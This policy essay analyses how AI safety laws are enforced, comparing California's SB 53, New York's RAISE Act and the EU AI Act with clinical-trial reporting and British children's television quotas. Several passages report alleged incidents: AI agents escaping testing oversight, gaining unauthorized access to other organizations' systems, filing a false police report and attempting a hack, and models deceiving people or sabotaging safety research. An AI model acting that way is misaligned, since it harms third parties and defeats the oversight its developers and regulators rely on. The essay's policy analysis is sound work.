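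Assigned auditors would be of limited use to the state if it never saw their full findings. Under AB 1405, the report goes to the company. SB 813 requires yearly reports from verification organizations, but these cover their methods and funding, not what they found at each developer. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and given the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database. An official could then compare the redacted and unredacted versions to see whether a redaction protected the public or only the developer.

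None of the November recommendations is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models. His statement, as CalMatters quoted it, did not mention assigned auditors.

### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Checking costs both the state and the developer money. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Assigning auditors and repeating some of their work would cost more. Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits, and one concern is how to introduce them without expanding government, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

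Developers should be able to afford the audits if the duty covers only those above the states' revenue threshold, since a $10 million audit would cost less than 2% of their revenue. Gujarat also shows that a cheap audit can be poor value. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that their reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though those figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and don't measure the value of an AI audit.

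A more serious objection is that an evaluator with access to an unreleased model could leak it or let hackers steal it, and every additional group of evaluators increases that risk. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and computers. SB 813 also makes cybersecurity lapses a factor in deciding whether a verification organization keeps its designation. The risk justifies limits on where evaluators work and what they publish, but not hiding the findings from the regulator, which can read a report without holding a copy of the model.

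There may also be too few qualified auditors. In their guidelines, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn that a proper evaluation can require experts in cybersecurity, privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety. They also want auditors to examine the incentives inside AI companies. Strict independence rules reduce the supply further, because some of the people who understand a frontier model best have recently worked on it. AB 1405's rule is fairly moderate. For 12 months, auditors may not assign someone to examine work that person was responsible for at the company.

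The state could begin with a narrower task and expand it as more people gain experience. The November report favours starting with catastrophic risk, and argues that a system of qualified auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms. Universities and nonprofits can also qualify as auditors under SB 813. But if the state set a demanding schedule before there were enough auditors, developers would probably receive many superficial audits.

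O'Shaughnessy argues that mandatory audits have a different problem, because companies that see an audit as a legal requirement tend to do the minimum, and auditors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan replies that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing only for show. The Gujarat results partly support both. Audits were mandatory for plants in both groups, and many audits under the old system were worthless. Audits became much more accurate when the auditors' incentives changed, although the plants' legal duty to be audited stayed the same.

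Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argues that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and which standards companies have to meet. He is right that nobody can pass or fail an audit without a standard, but auditors could begin much of the work before experts agree on how to measure danger. An auditor could discover that Dogwood had left out the 60% or tested the March version, even if nobody could say whether 50% was a safe limit.

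## What failure costs and who can enforce

An auditor might discover that Dogwood left the 60% score out of its safety report. Whether Dogwood would have taken that risk depends on how much it expected to lose if it was caught, and on whether anyone with the power to punish it would act.

### When compliance is the cheaper choice

A firm that cares only about cost will comply with a duty when

*pF* + *R* ≥ *c*

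Here *p* is the chance that an authority finds and punishes a breach, *F* is the size of the penalty, *R* is the loss the firm expects from damage to its reputation, and *c* is the cost of complying. The product *pF* is the expected penalty.

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion, and proper outside testing would cost $20 million. Its customers ignore safety reports, so *R* is zero. If the fine were $1 million, about 13 minutes of revenue, the developer would save $19 million by skipping the tests even if punishment were certain. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.2 billion. With only a 5% chance of punishment, the expected penalty would be $60 million, three times the cost of the tests, so the developer would run them.

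The smaller fine can still be enough to make a firm comply with a cheap duty. If posting a document costs $40,000, a 5% chance of a $1 million fine is an expected penalty of $50,000, so the firm will post it. Fines of this size may therefore get forms filed on time while doing almost nothing to encourage expensive testing. A report that would lose the developer $10 million in sales also counts as expensive, even if it is easy to post.

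The condition leaves out other reasons to comply. Many firms obey the law out of habit, because their lawyers insist on it, or because staff would object to a deliberate breach. A fine falls on the company, but its managers may worry more about their own money and careers, so a modest personal penalty might influence them more than a large corporate one. In a separate complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm to people in the state.

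Delay makes a penalty weaker. If the company pays the $1.2 billion fine four years after the breach and can earn 15% a year on its money in the meantime, the fine is equivalent to paying about $690 million at the time of the breach.

No penalty can take more than a company has. Anthropic stated in a November 2026 share-offering document that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A developer facing losses on that scale would go bankrupt long before paying for them, so the threat of paying afterwards gives it too little reason to prevent them. An authority can avoid this problem by penalizing missing reports and skipped tests before any disaster.

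### What the AI laws allow

The American and European maximums are far apart. The table applies them to the same developer with $40 billion in revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
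| Equivalent in revenue | 13 minutes | 13 minutes, then 39 minutes | 11 days |
| Chance of punishment needed to justify $20 million of testing | One violation is never enough | One violation is never enough | About 1.7% |
| Who seeks or imposes the fine | Attorney General, through a court | Attorney General, through a court | European Commission |
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

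New York's legislature first passed a bill with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with the governor cut both by 90%. Even the original fine for a first violation would have been too small to justify spending $20 million on testing, but the fine for a later violation would have been large enough if the chance of punishment was at least two-thirds.

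A maximum also overstates what a developer should expect to pay. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, but the largest fine under it, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the company's revenue for the previous year. If the Commission fined the example developer 0.5% of its revenue, or $200 million, a 5% chance of punishment would give an expected penalty of $10 million, and the developer would save money by skipping the tests.

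California and New York set their fines per violation, so the total fine depends largely on how a court counts violations. SB 53 ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation but does not specify whether a missing document counts as one violation in total, one per model or one per day.

A dispute over OpenAI's recent models illustrates the difference this could make. In May 2026 the company adopted a Frontier Governance Framework, which calls for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the watchdog group The Midas Project says OpenAI published none of these levels for three later releases (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra).

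If the allegation is right and a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty in California would be $3 million. Counting each missing level would give 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million. Under New York's limits, which did not yet apply, the totals would be $7 million and $34 million, assuming the court applied the higher limit for later violations to every violation after the first. Counting each day as a violation could produce far larger sums, but nothing in SB 53 clearly supports that.

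### The first accusations under SB 53

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching it with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards for such models, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

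OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also operate independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear.

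This dispute involves two of the weaknesses of a self-written framework. OpenAI wrote the rule and then, when it released the model in question, explained what the rule meant. Its defence also depends on a capability it cannot measure directly. To win a penalty, California would have to show that OpenAI's reading was wrong, or that the model was more autonomous than the company's tests indicated.

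OpenAI has also denied the September accusation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that the company did not publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. OpenAI says it assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, so the risk most relevant to that summer's incidents may not have been separately assessed.

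The September allegation is easier to check than the February one, since anyone can look for the levels in the published documents. The duty it concerns also looks easy to meet, provided OpenAI had done the assessments. A $1 million fine might be enough to make a company publish four numbers it already has, but it would be much too small to make one develop a reliable test for loss of control.

California has not announced a penalty under SB 53 in either case. Its Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so one may be under way. The European Commission has not announced a fine on any maker of a general-purpose model since it gained that power on August 2, 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of a fine so far is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

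### Large fines that nobody collected

The American duty to publish the results of clinical trials shows what can happen when a law has severe penalties and the regulator does not use them. Companies and universities had often left unfavourable results unpublished, so doctors could think a treatment was better than it was. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required the sponsors of most trials of drugs and medical devices to post summary results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov. The usual deadline is one year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome, though sponsors of unapproved products can often delay posting.

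The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine a sponsor up to $10,000, adjusted for inflation, for a breach. If the sponsor doesn't correct the breach within 30 days of a formal notice, the FDA can add up to the same amount for each further day. A year of daily fines could reach about $3.7 million for one trial, far more than the cost of filling in the forms.

*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under rules that took effect in 2017. Sponsors reported results on time for 40.9% of them. By September 2019, they had reported results, on time or late, for 63.8%, which left about 1,520 trials without posted results. The rate of on-time reporting had not improved since July 2018.

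The FDA had not collected any fines. If it had sent a notice about each of those trials with missing results and the sponsors had ignored the notices, the fines could have grown by about $15 million a day, or more than $5 billion over a year. These are upper limits, because most sponsors would probably have posted their results once the FDA wrote to them.

The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. The notice went to Acceleron, a drug company, which then submitted its results and paid no fine. By the end of 2024, the FDA had sent only a handful of formal notices and had not fined anyone. It had also written informally to several dozen other sponsors. The FDA said most of them then submitted their results.

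In the compliance condition, *F* was large but *p* was close to zero for a sponsor that had not heard from the FDA. A letter raised *p* because it told the sponsor that the FDA had noticed the missing results. The FDA could apparently have obtained many more results by sending more letters, at little cost and without imposing the fines.

The condition cannot fully explain the reporting rate. With almost no chance of a fine, a sponsor guided only by cost would rarely have reported, yet about two in five reported on time. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside industry and the federal government. Sponsors that ran many trials also did much better than those that ran few. Large companies probably had staff to file results, whereas a university researcher might forget or change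 jobs. Much of the non-compliance may have been neglect, which a reminder can fix more easily than it can reverse a decision to hide bad results.

Frontier developers are few, wealthy and well supplied with lawyers, so they resemble the clinical trial sponsors that did best. That should help them produce routine documents, but a well-organized company can still deliberately withhold embarrassing results. The clinical trial record also depended on a public register, which let outsiders count the missing results. Nobody outside the government can count missing incident reports in California, because the reports are confidential.

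### Required and voluntary studies of approved drugs

The 2007 law also strengthened the FDA's power to require research. Some side effects appear only after many people have taken a drug, or taken it for years, so the FDA often wants further studies after approval. Before 2007, it could order them in certain cases, such as when it had approved a drug early, on limited evidence. Otherwise it usually had to rely on companies' promises, known as postmarketing commitments.

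The government kept poor track of those promises. In 2006 the inspector general of the federal health department found that the FDA could not readily tell whether the studies were making progress. About a third of the companies' yearly progress reports were missing or incomplete.

The 2007 law let the FDA require a company to study a serious safety risk and fine it for failing to do so. The fine can reach $250,000 per violation, and if the violation continues after a notice, the total can reach $10 million in a single proceeding. The FDA still accepts voluntary commitments to study other questions.

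| | Required study | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Typical subject | A serious safety risk, or confirmation that a drug approved early works | Other questions about the drug, including how to manufacture it |
| Who sets the terms | The FDA, after discussion with the company | The company and the FDA, by agreement |
| If the company does not do it | Fines, and in some cases withdrawal of the drug | Mainly bad publicity, because the FDA lists the status of most studies |

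Comparing completion rates would not show how much the legal duty matters. The FDA requires studies mainly on serious safety questions, which can need thousands of patients and several years, while a commitment may involve a few months of laboratory work. Required studies could therefore finish later even if companies took them more seriously.

The overall record was mixed even after the FDA gained the legal power to require research. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed 614 studies dating from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% and had not started 20%. The rest were delayed or still in progress.

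The FDA's strongest threat is to take a drug off the market, but that also affects the patients who use it. Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth, won early approval in 2011 on condition that its maker run another trial. Results in 2019 showed that the drug did not work. In 2020 the FDA proposed withdrawing it, but the maker contested the decision and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. Congress now allows the FDA to require a confirming trial to be under way before it grants this kind of approval.

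A similar duty for AI would probably work best if the developer had to finish the research before releasing the model. Once thousands of businesses depend on a model, a threat to withdraw it over a missing study is much weaker. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time of release, which is the right moment, but it gives the state no power to block the release if the report is missing.

### Who may enforce

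Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but cannot seek fines. Having a single enforcer keeps the interpretation of the law consistent, so developers do not face conflicting demands. But the Attorney General's office must divide its attention between AI and everything else it enforces, and if it chooses not to act, nobody else can seek the penalty.

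An attorney general may also have influence over a company for reasons unrelated to AI law. In October 2025 OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring from a nonprofit into a group with a for-profit company. It signed a memorandum with California that kept the nonprofit in control and required the nonprofit to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the one-year deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that is otherwise very critical of how the company has carried out the agreement. The promise had a deadline and a result that anyone could check, and OpenAI made it when it needed something from the state, a combination few output obligations have.

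In New York, the AI office that receives developers' filings is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, while the Attorney General will bring cases in court. Specialist staff who read the filings should notice more breaches than an office that waits for complaints. If the AI office raised the chance of punishment from 1% to 10%, the expected penalty would rise tenfold without any change in the law. But for a $3 million fine, that would still be only $300,000, so the office will probably do more to get developers to file complete reports on time than to get them to do costly safety work.

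The European Commission can both investigate developers and penalize them. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require changes, and the Commission can then impose fines, which the EU's Court of Justice can review. The 3% maximum also applies to a developer that refuses to hand over requested information, gives misleading answers or denies access to a model for an evaluation, so refusing to cooperate does little to reduce the fine a developer risks. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its maker, and an independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office to risks, so the Commission doesn't have to find every problem itself.

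Employees can raise the chance of detection more than anyone, because they may know about an incident that the company never reported. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The main protection covers only staff whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a suppressed test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

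A protected employee can sue the company for retaliation but cannot sue to collect the penalty for the breach. Under other American laws, someone who reports fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of large penalties to people whose information leads to them. A 30% share of a $1 million fine under SB 53 would be $300,000, which would be poor compensation for a well-paid researcher who might never work for a leading developer again.

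Private citizens cannot enforce SB 53, but they can try suing under more general laws. In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The groups allege that the companies cannot reliably control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. They cite incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. No court has yet tested these claims.

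The groups have a harder task than the state would. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and they cannot collect civil penalties. An advocacy group can sometimes meet the loss requirement by showing that it diverted staff and money to deal with the problem. The suit could lead to a court order against five developers at once, which is more than any public authority has yet sought.

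Citizens can also sue a regulator that neglects its duties. In 2020 a federal judge ruled for a journalist and a doctor, finding that the government had misread the clinical trials law and wrongly excused many trials that ended before 2017 from reporting their results. The ruling restored the duty to report but could not make the FDA collect fines, and American courts rarely order an agency to punish someone.

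Allowing anyone to sue over a missing safety report would make punishment more likely, but it could make the reports worse. California's Proposition 65, a disclosure law that voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Private parties can sue over a missing warning and keep a quarter of the penalty. Many businesses now post warnings even when they have not established a significant risk, because an unnecessary warning is cheaper than a lawsuit. AI developers might similarly publish long lists of conceivable dangers without indicating which ones are likely. Allowing lawsuits only over reports that a developer has not published at all would reduce this risk.

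### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the nonprofit and the company it controls. The suit arose from the Hugging Face attack in July but also covers other incidents. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its title page, including the Unfair Competition Law. California alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

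The other ground is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state stop conduct that harms or endangers a large part of the community. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

California's general laws suit this case better in several respects than SB 53, the state's law for frontier developers. SB 53 does not require developers to test their models safely, and its definition of a critical safety incident may not cover the July attack. A claim of unfair or fraudulent conduct does not depend on that definition. General law also gives the court stronger remedies. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas the state is asking the court to change how OpenAI operates and make it give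 up profits from the alleged misconduct. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Engadget, 2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total again depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue for a company with $40 billion a year. If it instead counted every customer who received a misleading assurance, 100,000 customers would bring the total to $500 million.

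Courts have accepted large violation counts before. California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and the trial judge imposed $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations, most of them individual marketing communications. An appeal in 2022 reduced the total to about $302 million. The OpenAI case may differ, because the state would have to show how many people each safety statement reached and whether it was likely to mislead them.

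Public nuisance is a less predictable ground for a lawsuit. California counties and cities used it against former makers of lead paint in a case that began in 2000. A court ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion in 2014, an appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the state had stretched the doctrine too far. A similar dispute over AI could outlast several generations of models unless the court grants a temporary order early on.

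General law also gives developers little advance notice of what they must do. Under SB 53, a company can check its framework against a list of ten topics. It is much harder to predict whether a court will consider a testing method unfair or decide that its risks outweigh its value. If California wins, the order will bind OpenAI but not its competitors, though they would probably study it closely.

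### The dispute over information

California alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation that led to the suit. At the end of September, Attorney General Bonta's office served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office also asked the public to come forward with information.

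According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described some incidents in general terms. The state says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, it would have made employees, the most likely source of the missing details, less likely to provide them.

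OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. When OpenAI received the subpoena, Pusateri had promised to provide information about the attack and the company's response.

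Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has published more about the July attack than SB 53 clearly required, and the company itself supplied the figure of more than 80 incidents. NPR notes that this number was higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly, so the state's questions produced new information. But a company can publish a thorough account of one well-known incident and still withhold details of dozens of others. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI did so, because it has not seen the subpoenas or the full replies.

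A company can also have legitimate reasons for a slow or redacted reply. Incident records may describe vulnerabilities that other organizations have not yet fixed, or contain advice from the company's lawyers. A company that expects a lawsuit has a strong incentive to disclose as little as possible, which supports the argument that fear of punishment makes firms less candid. But OpenAI had already received public scrutiny and promised to cooperate, and California still says it did not get the records it needed.

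If a company resists an investigative subpoena in California, the state has to ask a judge to order compliance, and the company faces punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the judge. Now that California has sued OpenAI, it can use the stronger tools of civil litigation, including questioning the company's staff under oath. Those tools are still slower than a duty to report each loss of control within a few days, which would have given the state a record of the incidents before it needed to investigate them.

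## Commercial television as a long-run test

SB 53 has been in force for about a year, too short to show how an output obligation holds up over time. British commercial television has had such obligations since 1955. Its companies had to broadcast programmes that advertisers alone would not have paid for, including children's drama and regional news. In 2003 Parliament removed the minimum hours for children's programmes but kept those for news, so the two can be compared.

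### What ITV owed for its licences

ITV began as a network of regional companies working under contract to a public regulator. Frequencies were scarce, so a company usually had no rival for television advertising in its region. Roy Thomson, who ran the Scottish company, called his contract a licence to print money. In return, the regulator expected news, religious, regional and children's programmes, some of which earned less than a quiz show would have in the same slot. It could also refuse to renew a contract, as it did with Southern and Westward in 1980.

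The Broadcasting Act 1990 replaced this system with an auction. Applicants had to pass a quality test, and the highest sealed bid then normally won. Carlton bid about £43 million a year for weekday London, while Central, which had no competitor in the Midlands, kept its licence for £2,000. A new regulator, the Independent Television Commission, punished breaches after the event instead of approving schedules in advance. The Act still required the Commission to ensure that ITV gave children's programmes enough time.

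The regional companies began to buy each other once the government relaxed the ownership rules. In 2004 the two largest groups merged to form ITV plc, which held 11 of the 15 regional licences. As a result, one board decided how much children's television most of the network would pay for.

By then, under the Communications Act 2003, the commercial public service broadcasters (ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5) still had to meet measurable minimums for news, current affairs and original productions, but their duties on children's programmes were softer. Each company had to publish its plans every year and consult Ofcom, the new regulator, before making a significant change. The public service broadcasters, including the BBC, also had to provide between them "a suitable quantity and range" of high-quality original programmes for children. Because that duty was collective, a company could stop making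 children's programmes without clearly breaking it, as long as the BBC made enough.

### Why Ofcom could not stop the 2008 cut

ITV's main channel still showed ten hours of children's programmes a week in 2005. By 2007 this had fallen to four hours plus an hour of film, and for 2008 the company proposed two hours plus the film. Prosser (2008), in *Regulator Unable to Take Action Against Major Reduction in Children’s Programmes*, describes what happened next:

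1. Ofcom decided that the cut was a significant change, so ITV had to consult it.
2. Ofcom acknowledged that ITV was under financial pressure but told the company that it would be inappropriate to go below the 2007 level.
3. ITV raised its offer to two and a half hours and slightly reduced the film.
4. Ofcom asked for more, and ITV refused.
5. Ofcom concluded that ITV had "taken account" of its opinion, as the Act required, and that it could do nothing further.

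The regulator still believed the cut should not happen at all, but ITV had complied with the law by listening and adding half an hour.

The Act also gave Ofcom a stronger power to impose detailed rules on a broadcaster that seriously failed to fulfil its public service role, unless economic or market conditions excused the failure. Because Ofcom accepted that the market was difficult, this power was of little use, and the exception weakened it most when companies had the most reason to make cuts.

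### What the official figures show

Ofcom's *Children's content review* (2018) gives figures for each channel from 2006, three years after the Act. In the table, "new" means British programmes shown for the first time, and spending is adjusted for inflation.

| Measure | 2006 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New children's hours, ITV main channel | 158 | 47 | −70% |
| New children's hours, Channel 5 | 150 | 32 | −79% |
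| All children's hours on Channel 5, including repeats | 1,342 | 1,316 | −2% |
| Children's factual hours on ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 | 102 | 3 | −97% |
| Children's drama hours on the same three channels | Over 200 | 0 | −100% |
| Spending on new children's programmes, all public service channels | £116 million | £70 million | −40% |

Channel 5's total hours of children's programming barely changed, but 90% of that programming in 2017 consisted of repeats. Its American owner, Viacom, had voluntarily promised at least 600 hours a year of British-made children's programmes until 2024. The promise did not require the hours to be new, so Channel 5 could keep it with a small number of new programmes.

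The mix of children's programmes also changed. Channel 5 showed 26 hours of pre-school programmes in 2006 and 1,190 in 2017. Pre-school series are cheaper to supply because small children like repeats and toy makers help to pay for the characters. Older children lost the most, and by 2017 no public service channel, including the BBC's, made programmes specifically for those aged 13 to 15. The companies had moved towards programmes that made commercial sense, leaving the BBC to provide most of the rest.

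Ofcom's totals leave out hours on CITV, the separate children's channel ITV launched in 2006, because it had no public service duties. CITV showed 58 hours of new British programmes in 2017, about 1% of its schedule. The spending figures also exclude money from outside investors such as foreign broadcasters, a source of funding that had become more important.

### The claim of a 95% fall

Campaigners often cite a much larger figure for the decline. Pact, the trade body for independent producers, said that the commercial public service channels had cut spending on children's programmes by 95% since 2003. Pennington (2015), in *producers back campaign to halt kids tv*, reports that this left £3 million a year, which implies that the channels spent about £60 million in 2003.

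The figure covers only the commercial companies' spending. It excludes the BBC and does not measure how many programmes children could watch. The same campaign reported much smaller falls on broader measures. Across all the public service broadcasters, including the BBC, the volume of original children's programmes fell by 68% between 2003 and 2013. Spending fell by 45% after the Act, according to TBI Vision's *UK commercial PSBs attacked over kids investment*, which cites Ofcom's 2014 annual report.

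Ofcom's channel figures make the 95% fall in spending plausible but don't confirm it, because they start in 2006 and measure hours. *Speaking with One Voice* (Carter and Steemers, 2025) cites Ofcom data showing that by 2011 ITV's new hours had fallen to 61 and Channel 5's to 22, a total of 83 hours and 73% fewer than in 2006. If about a quarter of the hours remained but only a twentieth of the spending, the companies would have been paying about a fifth as much for each new hour. The dates don't match exactly, but this fits ITV's statement that it can pay only a small part of the cost of a new children's series and that other investors must cover the rest.

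Carter and Steemers also report that new hours on the commercial channels fell from 1,584 to 778 between 2006 and 2011. Those totals must include the BBC, since ITV and Channel 5 had only 308 new hours between them in 2006. Commercial hours fell by a larger proportion than the totals did, but from a much smaller base.

### The power that came back in 2017

The Digital Economy Act 2017 gave Ofcom the power to publish criteria for children's programmes and, if necessary, set quotas for ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5. Many producers, academics and charities urged Ofcom to use the power. The broadcasters replied that they could not afford new duties unless Ofcom reduced others, such as their news quotas.

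Ofcom decided against quotas in July 2018, mainly because children were leaving broadcast television. Between 2010 and 2017, viewing fell by 40% among children aged 4 to 9 and by 47% among those aged 10 to 15. A quota on ITV's main channel might have produced programmes that few children watched, and Ofcom's power to set quotas did not cover YouTube or Netflix. But two-thirds of children still watched a public service channel every week. Ofcom asked the three companies to write plans instead and said it would consider the results when their licences came up for renewal.

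Ofcom's *Children’s content review* (2019) sets out what they offered:

| Company | Offer |
|---|---|
| ITV | Raise CITV's budget by almost 10% in 2019, and develop online news for ages 12 to 15 |
| Channel 4 | Start an online service for ages 13 to 16, mainly on YouTube |
| Channel 5 | Double the budget of its pre-school block, *Milkshake!*, and raise new hours from 29 to 50 a year by 2021 |

Ofcom welcomed the plans and set no conditions. The threat of quotas probably had some effect, since the companies made these offers only after Ofcom asked for them. But Channel 5's target was a third of what it had shown in 2006, and ITV's promise covered a single year's budget for a channel it closed in 2023.

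At about the same time, in 2019, the government set up the Young Audiences Content Fund, which gave £44 million in public grants and supported 61 productions. Carter and Steemers put its output at more than 250 hours. The government let the fund close in 2022, although an independent evaluation had found that it worked. Three years later, Channel 5's president, Sarah Rose, still said she was disappointed by the closure (Mann, 2025, *C5's Rose responds to Ofcom PSM review*).

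The decline has continued since. Ofcom's *Review of Public Service Media* (2024) finds that hours of new children's programmes on all the public service channels were 16% lower in the five years to 2023 than in the previous five. Ofcom nevertheless concluded that the broadcasters had together fulfilled their purposes. Because the duty is collective, one type of programme can shrink for almost 20 years without putting any company in breach.

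In its latest review, *Transmission Critical* (2025), Ofcom warned that financial pressure would probably do most damage to less commercial programmes such as children's television and news. It wanted YouTube to make public service programmes easier to find, and recommended that any new funding prioritise socially valuable programmes that attract little advertising, but it did not propose quotas for children's programmes. Some countries raise such funding through a levy on streaming services, though the British government has said it has no plans for one.

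### Did losing the quotas cause the decline?

The end of the quotas came close to several other changes, and any of them could have led ITV to cut.

| Year | What changed | ITV's weekly children's hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The BBC launched two children's channels | |
| 2003 | The Communications Act removed the quotas | |
| 2005 | | 10 |
| 2006 | ITV launched CITV and closed its children's production unit; Ofcom announced limits on advertising unhealthy food to children | |
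| 2007 | The advertising limits began to take effect | 4, plus 1 of film |
| 2008 | | 2.5, plus slightly less film |

ITV kept to ten hours for some time after the Act, which suggests that losing the quotas did not push it to cut. The pressure came from children, who were among the first viewers to move to specialist channels, and from the advertising limits, which removed income from the programmes that remained. But because the quotas were gone, ITV could respond by cutting after only listening to the regulator's objections, instead of needing its permission.

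Pact blames both the lost quotas and the advertising limits. The limits can't be the whole explanation, because they were only starting to take effect in 2007, and ITV had cut its hours by more than half by then. But ITV could have been preparing for them, since the debate about unhealthy food had gone on for years.

Comparison with the BBC gives a rough way to separate the causes. The BBC carries no advertising and did not lose quotas as the commercial channels did, but it faced the same competition for young viewers. Its hours of new children's programmes fell by 46% between 2006 and 2011. If ITV and Channel 5 had cut at the same rate, their 308 hours would have fallen to about 166, but they showed only 83. On this calculation, a decline like the BBC's accounts for 142 of the 225 lost hours, and causes specific to commercial television account for the remaining 83 lost hours.

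Those 83 hours reflect both the lost quotas and the lost advertising, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. The comparison is also imperfect because the BBC had its own reasons to cut, including a strategy of making fewer, bigger programmes. Because the figures start in 2006, they also miss any cuts the companies made immediately after the 2003 Act. Still, the BBC's decline suggests that the Act was not the only cause.

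### Who paid for the duties

ITV has a different explanation. In its submission to Ofcom's review, *Ofcom Children’s Content Review*, it argued that "the regulation of monopoly" had paid for unprofitable programmes. When ITV had little competition, its licences were worth far more than the duties cost. New channels reduced the value of the licences, and the duties became unaffordable.

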